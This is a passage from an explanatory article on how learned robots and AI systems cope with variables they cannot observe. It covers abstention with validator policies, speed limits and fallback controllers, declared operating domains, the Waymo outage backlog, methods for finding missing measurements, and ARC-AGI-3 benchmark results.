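A mentor may not be available to answer questions during deployment. Goel and colleagues study a learner that instead receives recordings in advance. It has demonstrations from a training environment, with the expert's actions, and recordings of the same expert in the new environment that show only which states the expert visited. For a self-driving car, these could be dashcam videos without the steering data. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends Rejectron's search for rival rules to whole journeys:

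1. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the demonstrated actions.
2. Choose one of them, π₀, to control the robot.
3. Choose a small set of the others as *validators*. On nearly all recorded journeys, some validator should disagree with π₀ at least as early as any given candidate does.
4. Run π₀ until a validator disagrees with it, then stop.

If the expert's policy is among the candidates, it also remains after step 1. The validators therefore usually stop π₀ before it does something the expert would not. Until then, π₀ takes the same actions as the expert and reaches the same kinds of states.

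A few validators are enough. If an engineer draws K + 1 policies at random from the same distribution, the chance that a particular one disagrees with π₀ before all the others is at most 1/(K + 1), so the other K nearly always catch the disagreement in time. Goel and colleagues use a theorem from game theory to show that a single way of drawing validators works against every candidate.

Let M be the number of candidates, m the number of demonstrations, n the number of recordings, C the largest possible cost of a journey and η a tolerance that the engineer chooses. Leaving out a small term for approximate computation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

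share of journeys stopped in the training environment ≤ Z/m,

extra cost before stopping in the new environment ≤ C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n),

where Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) × ln M + ln(5/δ), and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

With a million candidates, 100,000 journeys of each kind, η = 10% and δ = 5%, the robot stops on at most 2% of training journeys, and its extra loss is at most 22% of C. With 10 million journeys of each kind and η = 1%, the bounds are 0.2% and 2.2%. These bounds do not depend on the length of a journey, which is an advantage over applying Rejectron at every step. But if C stands for a fatal fall, an extra 2.2% probability of one is still far too high.

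Goel and colleagues tested a practical approximation in which the expert takes over when the policy stops. The table shows what share of the gap this method closed between the expert and an imitator that never stops.

| Task | Change in the new environment | Gap recovered | Stops in the training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (video game) | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
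| Freeway (video game) | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (video game) | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walking | Motors at 40% of normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing validators carefully clearly helped only on the pendulum. On the other tasks, a random committee did about as well. When the researchers shoved the walker once at the start, the method recovered nothing, because the later states looked like those in training. In Space Invaders with a different version of the expert, handing over late was worse than never handing over.

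If no candidate matches the expert perfectly, the bound includes a term proportional to √Δ, where Δ is the chance that the best candidate acts differently from the expert at least once in a journey. A similar bound holds if different people provide the demonstrations and the recordings. In case B of world 2, the expert stops at wax that no candidate can see. On a journey across 20 floors, each with a 5% chance of being waxed, Δ is 64%, so the bound is useless.

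Like Rejectron, the method needs data from the new environment, and after a large shift it may stop the robot on nearly every journey. The guarantee either doesn't cover what happens after a stop or holds only if the expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

### Limits on speed and force

All these methods become cautious only when something looks unfamiliar. A hard limit applies on every floor, so it works equally well in cases A and B.

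If the motor controller of a 50 kg robot caps its speed at 0.5 metres per second, the robot's kinetic energy is at most ½ × 50 × 0.5² = 6.25 joules, compared with 100 joules at 2 metres per second. The cap limits the energy the robot's motion can bring to a collision, whatever the learned software outputs and whatever is on the floor.

The proof still uses a model of the world in which the robot has a known mass, an accurate speed sensor and level ground under it. At the top of a 3-metre staircase, the same robot has 50 × 9.8 × 3 = 1,470 joules of potential energy, which the speed limit does not reduce. If the controller measures only wheel speed, the robot can also exceed the limit by sliding. A cap on motor force limits how hard the robot can push but not the damage it does, since a force that a closed door withstands could tip over a shelf.

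A speed limit can also ensure that the robot stops in time. On level ground, the braking distance at speed v is

v² / (2 × grip × 9.8),

where grip is the coefficient of friction. To stop within 20 cm, the robot can travel at 1.4 metres per second if the grip is 0.5, but only 0.63 if wax has reduced it to 0.1. An engineer who assumes that the grip is at least 0.1 everywhere can set the limit at 0.63 without knowing which floors have wax, or even that wax exists. An unrepresented variable then does no harm as long as its effect stays within the assumed range. On an oil spill with a grip of 0.02, the robot would need a full metre to stop.

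### A simple fallback controller

A fixed speed limit slows the robot even when it is far from any staircase. The alternative is to let the learned controller drive and have a simple program take over and brake whenever the robot is about to lose its last chance to stop.

A state is *recoverable* if braking from it would stop the robot before the stairs. A checker predicts the state that the learned controller's next action would lead to. The robot takes the action if that state is recoverable and brakes otherwise. A robot that starts in a recoverable state then remains in one, because every approved action leads to a recoverable state and so does braking. The proof holds for any output from the learned controller, so it requires no assumption about the controller's training data.

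The checker needs the right braking distance. At 1 metre per second, a robot on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs 10 cm to stop. If the checker assumes this coefficient and brakes 10 cm from an edge, but wax has lowered the coefficient to 0.1, the robot needs 51 cm and goes over the edge at about 0.9 metres per second. The guarantee fails because the checker's model leaves out the wax. Assuming a coefficient of 0.1 everywhere restores the guarantee for wax, but the robot then has to brake much earlier on plain floors too.

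The argument also requires somewhere safe to stop. A wheeled robot can stand on a level floor for as long as necessary, but a drone's battery runs down as it hovers, so its fallback must be to land. A state is therefore recoverable only if the drone can reach a landing site from it. If no site is within range, no state is recoverable and the proof doesn't cover even the first action. The drone can then only choose the option it estimates to be least dangerous, and its estimates may be unreliable in an unfamiliar situation.

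### Declared operating domains

Engineers can also declare the conditions under which a system may operate, known as its *operational design domain*. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) cites a 2019 report by eleven automotive companies whose principles for automated driving include specifying and verifying this domain.

A declared domain turns an assumption such as "no floor has wax on it" into a condition of use. Someone has to check that condition, but it doesn't have to be the robot. The building manager could keep the robot out of any building whose cleaning contract includes wax, which would work even in case B.

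Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, applied such a limit in November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Days later, the company announced another pause, this time before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). It could make that decision from a weather forecast, without relying on any car to recognise a flood. However, a declared domain can exclude only conditions that someone has thought of.

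### When many machines ask at once

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, the mentor answers within the same round, so the agent is never in danger while it waits. In practice, however, a system can be left waiting in a hazardous place, as when a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left many of Waymo's cars waiting in traffic.

Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), confirms the main facts. The outage affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests came in that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over.

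The cars recognised dark traffic lights and had a rule for them, so the lights were not an unrepresented variable. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and said it did not look like a failure of the cars' software.

Bounds on the total number of questions do not prevent a surge of requests from overloading the assistants who answer them. The bounds concern one agent over a long period, whereas a single event can make a whole fleet of cars ask for help within the same hour. Suppose a team of assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 10. If an outage raises this to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach an assistant.

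Waiting also caused problems. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City dispatchers called the company's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo explained that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary of a city hearing written by the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

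Automated-driving standards use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition needs a minimum standard, so that simply pausing in an active lane does not automatically qualify. A fallback that is safe for one car can also fail when hundreds use it at once. In the Waymo traffic jams, some of the stalled taxis were blocking one another, so assistants may have had to free particular cars before others could move.

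According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to contact an assistant. This should shorten the queue for assistants in the next power cut, but it also removes a human check from those crossings. An event that nobody at the company has anticipated could still cause the whole fleet to contact assistants at once.

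## How can a system find the variable it is missing?

A speed limit can protect the robot from wax, but the robot still doesn't learn that wax exists. In case B, its images contain no trace of the wax, so the only evidence is the outcome of each crossing. Suppose engineers expect the robot to slip on 1% of dry-looking floors because of worn wheels. In world 2, wax makes about 10% of dry-looking floors slippery. If 10 of the next 100 crossings end in a slip, worn wheels are a poor explanation, since a 1% slip rate would produce ten or more slips in fewer than one in ten million sets of 100 crossings.

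### Hidden variable or plain randomness?

The slips show that something has changed, but not that a variable is missing. One dry-looking floor in ten may have a hidden property that always causes a slip, or every dry-looking floor may now cause a slip one time in ten by chance. If the robot crosses each floor only once, any record of slips is as probable under one explanation as under the other, so crossing more floors this way would not settle the question.

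Crossing each floor twice would help show whether a hidden property causes the slips or they are random. Slips would happen on both crossings for about 10 floors in 100 if a hidden property causes them, but for only about 1 in 100 if they are random.

More generally, let Y be the outcome, x the input and u a variable that the input doesn't record. Then

Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, u) | x] + Var(E[Y | x, u] | x).

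The first term of the sum is the variance that remains when u is known, and the second is the variance due to u. Single crossings reveal only the total variance, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the example. If u stays the same between two crossings and the remaining randomness is independent, the covariance of the two outcomes equals the second term. This covariance is 0.09 if a hidden property causes the slips and zero if they are random.

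A variable that changes between crossings, such as condensation that evaporates within a minute, still looks like randomness. Repetition also doesn't identify the variable, because the slippery floors may differ from the others in several ways. To identify it, engineers need to intervene. They could strip the coating from a random half of the slippery floors and send the robot across all of them again. If the slips stop only on the stripped floors, the coating was the cause. But someone has to suspect the coating first, and the tests themselves cause slips, which makes them unsafe in places like the top of a staircase.

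### Buying a new measurement

*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) automates part of this search. In its example, a community health centre trains a model on the records of patients with a cough and shortness of breath. Some of the patients have lung cancer, but the centre has no CT scanner, so its records list them under asthma or pneumonia. Unlike the wax, the missing variable varied among the training patients, but nobody measured it.

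One sign of a missing variable is that the model's predictions for a group of patients remain uncertain even with much more data. This does not prove a hidden disease exists, because asthma and pneumonia may be hard to tell apart with the available measurements. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the learner needs new measurements.

The method starts with a *rejection model*, a selective classifier with a loss of 1 for an error and θ for a rejection, where θ is less than 0.5. The model should therefore answer only if the more likely label has a probability of at least 1 − θ. If the model has to reject too many patients to reach the desired accuracy, the learner scores each of K candidate measurements by how low the average loss becomes when the model can use it.

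Suppose θ, the penalty for each rejection, is 0.2 and the model is unsure about 100 patients, of whom 40 have asthma, 40 have pneumonia and 20 have cancer. Without a scan it rejects them all, for a total penalty of 20. With a scan that separates the three diseases, it can answer for the 80 patients with asthma or pneumonia. It still rejects the 20 cancer patients, because half of their records list asthma and half pneumonia, so the penalty falls to 4. A useless measurement, such as shoe size, would leave the penalty at 20. The scan therefore scores better even though no record mentions cancer, and the patients the model still rejects are the suspected new class.

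Suppose a budget allows B measurements, each of one candidate variable in one patient. The simplest plan is to give each of the K candidates B/K measurements. *Median elimination* instead works in about log₂ K rounds, splitting each round's budget equally among the remaining candidates and then dropping the worse half. With eight candidates and a budget of 2,400, an equal split measures each candidate in 300 patients. Median elimination measures each of the eight in 100 patients, each of the best four in 200 more and each of the best two in 400 more, so the winner has data from 700 patients.

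The new model may still have too little data to match the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the two in a *cascade*. The original model classifies patients when its confidence is high and passes the rest to the new model. Patients whom both models reject are suspected of belonging to the new class, and further layers could examine them using more measurements.

### The cost of not knowing what to measure

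Zhang and colleagues bound the *excess risk*, the gap between a model's expected loss and the lowest achievable with the best candidate. If engineers know which candidate is best, they can use the whole budget of B patients on it, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. If they split the budget equally among K candidates, each gets B/K patients, and the bound shrinks in proportion to √(K/B). For eight candidates and a budget of 2,400, these rates are 0.020 and 0.058, leaving out constants. An equal split would need eight times the budget to match the lower figure. Under further assumptions, median elimination reduces the extra factor from √K to √(log K).

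If the type of model is too limited, both bounds also include an error that no budget can remove. More seriously, they measure error against the recorded labels, so they guarantee a model that is nearly as good as possible at predicting what the doctors wrote down. Such a model may not find the cancer patients. It does in the example above because the wrong labels were random. If the doctors had recorded every cancer as asthma, a model with the scan would make the same mistake with high confidence.

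Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment on images of handwritten digits, measured in six ways. They gave the learner one kind of measurement, offered the other five as candidates, and hid one group of digits by giving its images the labels of two other groups. The budgets in the table are shares of the cost of taking every candidate measurement of every training image.

| Accuracy, by original measurement | Nothing new | 10% budget | 30% budget |
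|---|---|---|---|
| Morphological features (the weakest) | 57.5% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7% | 75.9% | 89.4% |
| Profile correlations (the strongest) | 93.4% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

The method helped a great deal when the original measurement was poor, but it didn't help when the measurement was already good. With a good measurement, the cascade prevented a large loss of accuracy, since the new model alone was only 71.8% accurate with a 10% budget.

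Another experiment used sensors on nine parts of the body, with jogging recorded as either walking or running. The learner started with one sensor and had to choose another from the remaining eight. It chose one of the best two for eight of the nine starting sensors.

People still have to supply the list of candidate measurements, so the method can't discover one that nobody has thought of. It also assumes that confident predictions are correct. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that without it, someone would have to provide correct labels from measurements too weak to determine them.

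The robot violates this assumption in case B of world 2. If it classifies every wet floor as slippery and every dry-looking floor as safe, it is correct on 95% of deployment floors. Zhang and colleagues required the same accuracy of confident predictions in their experiments, so nothing would prompt the robot to look for another sensor. Training data alone would not help it choose one, because a gloss sensor would have given the same reading on every unwaxed floor.

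### When features appear or vanish

A new sensor adds a column to the data, but the deployed model may be unable to use that column. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested TabPFN v2, a model for tables that learns from labelled rows in its input, without further training. The model could not process columns that appeared only in the test data, so the researchers removed them. This did not lower its accuracy, but a robot that ignored its new gloss sensor would slip as often as before. Any model would need some labelled rows with the new column to learn what its values mean.

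Losing columns reduced accuracy more, even though the researchers filled the gaps with substitute values. On two-class tasks, TabPFN v2's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 80.9% when 20% of the columns were missing, and to 63.5% when 60% were. The accuracy of CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, fell from 86.9% to 83.4% and 71.4%, respectively.

### Learning new rules by acting

An agent can also investigate a change through its own actions. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that plans with a list of known actions and their effects in a simple grid world inspired by the video game Minecraft. In one test, trees suddenly break only if the agent is holding an axe. The agent detects the change when an action does not have its expected effect, then learns a replacement by trial and error, favouring the failed action and any new ones as it explores. It earns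 1,000 points for reaching a state from which it can continue its plan, and loses 350 if it gets past the obstacle but can no longer reach its goal, for example because it has wasted materials.

One version of Goel and colleagues' agent learned to use the axe in about 2,350 steps and succeeded 95% of the time. An agent that started from its earlier training but had no planner needed about 98,000 steps and succeeded 90% of the time. When a new kind of rubber tree appeared, Goel and colleagues' agent needed 28,500 steps to learn the task, and neither of the two comparison agents learned it.

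This is closer to case A than to case B, because the agent's sensors recorded the axe and the rubber tree as new kinds of object. The method handles only changes that make an action fail, and it assumes that some plan still works. Running tens of thousands of trials on a real robot would be expensive.

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested changes that can be harder to see. It used a version of Angry Birds, a game in which players launch birds from a slingshot. Agents get a screenshot and a list of objects, but no information about mass or friction. The researchers applied eight changes to five kinds of physical task, and designed every altered task so that players had to deal with the change to solve it.

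The 47 human players noticed the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first altered task. They took slightly longer when they could notice it only by interacting with the objects, needing an average of 1.19 tasks for a stronger updraught compared with 1.00 for reversed gravity.

The best agents had information about when the change happened. They also had 40 altered tasks in which to adapt, while people had four. In the second half of those tasks, the best agent passed 63% with the stronger updraught, compared with 78% for people in their last two. With objects that had become magnetic, the best agent passed 75% and people 69%. With reversed gravity, people passed 92%, but the adaptive agents passed at most 1%, which was worse than the 3% from shooting at random. The agents aimed with a supplied program that calculated shots for normal gravity, and they could not revise it.

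### ARC-AGI-3

Recent frontier models are much better at working out unfamiliar rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions or stated goal, so they must discover the rules and what counts as winning. The designers avoided resemblance to existing games, and they checked that the new games differed from one another by testing whether one short program could solve two of them. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, which penalises trying everything. People could solve all the games, but frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

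Scores since then have depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that controls what a model can retain and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything they had observed, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing its weights. If a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with more reasoning and kept the better result.

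Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the results of GPT-6.2 Astra with the provider adapter and of the competition winner, Tufa Labs. GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | System | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model | Standard harness | 0.51% |
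| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness of Zeng and colleagues, public games | 95.35% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs | Competition, able to run offline | 72.56% |

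Some of the early failures were due to memory. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of keeping that reasoning and condensing the history.

The successful systems ran experiments similar to those the robot's engineers would need. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game's rules with short batches of actions, then save the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. The agents scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Frontier models can therefore learn unfamiliar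 rules quickly from their own actions, at least in these games.

The robot's problem is harder than the games in two ways. First, the games are deterministic, as ARC Prize notes, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. If a result differs, the player must have overlooked part of the state, because randomness can't explain it. Second, mistakes in the games do little harm. They use up extra actions or lose a level, and some games have an undo button.

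Like the robot's 1,000 test floors without a slip, a high score supports conclusions only about further cases from the same source. It does not guarantee anything about games from elsewhere, which could be quite different. Developers may also have trained a model on many similar tasks, which would make the test games less novel than they seem. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence of such training on the earlier, static ARC puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number although the prompt did not include the colour code.

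Success in the games does not ensure success at ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.
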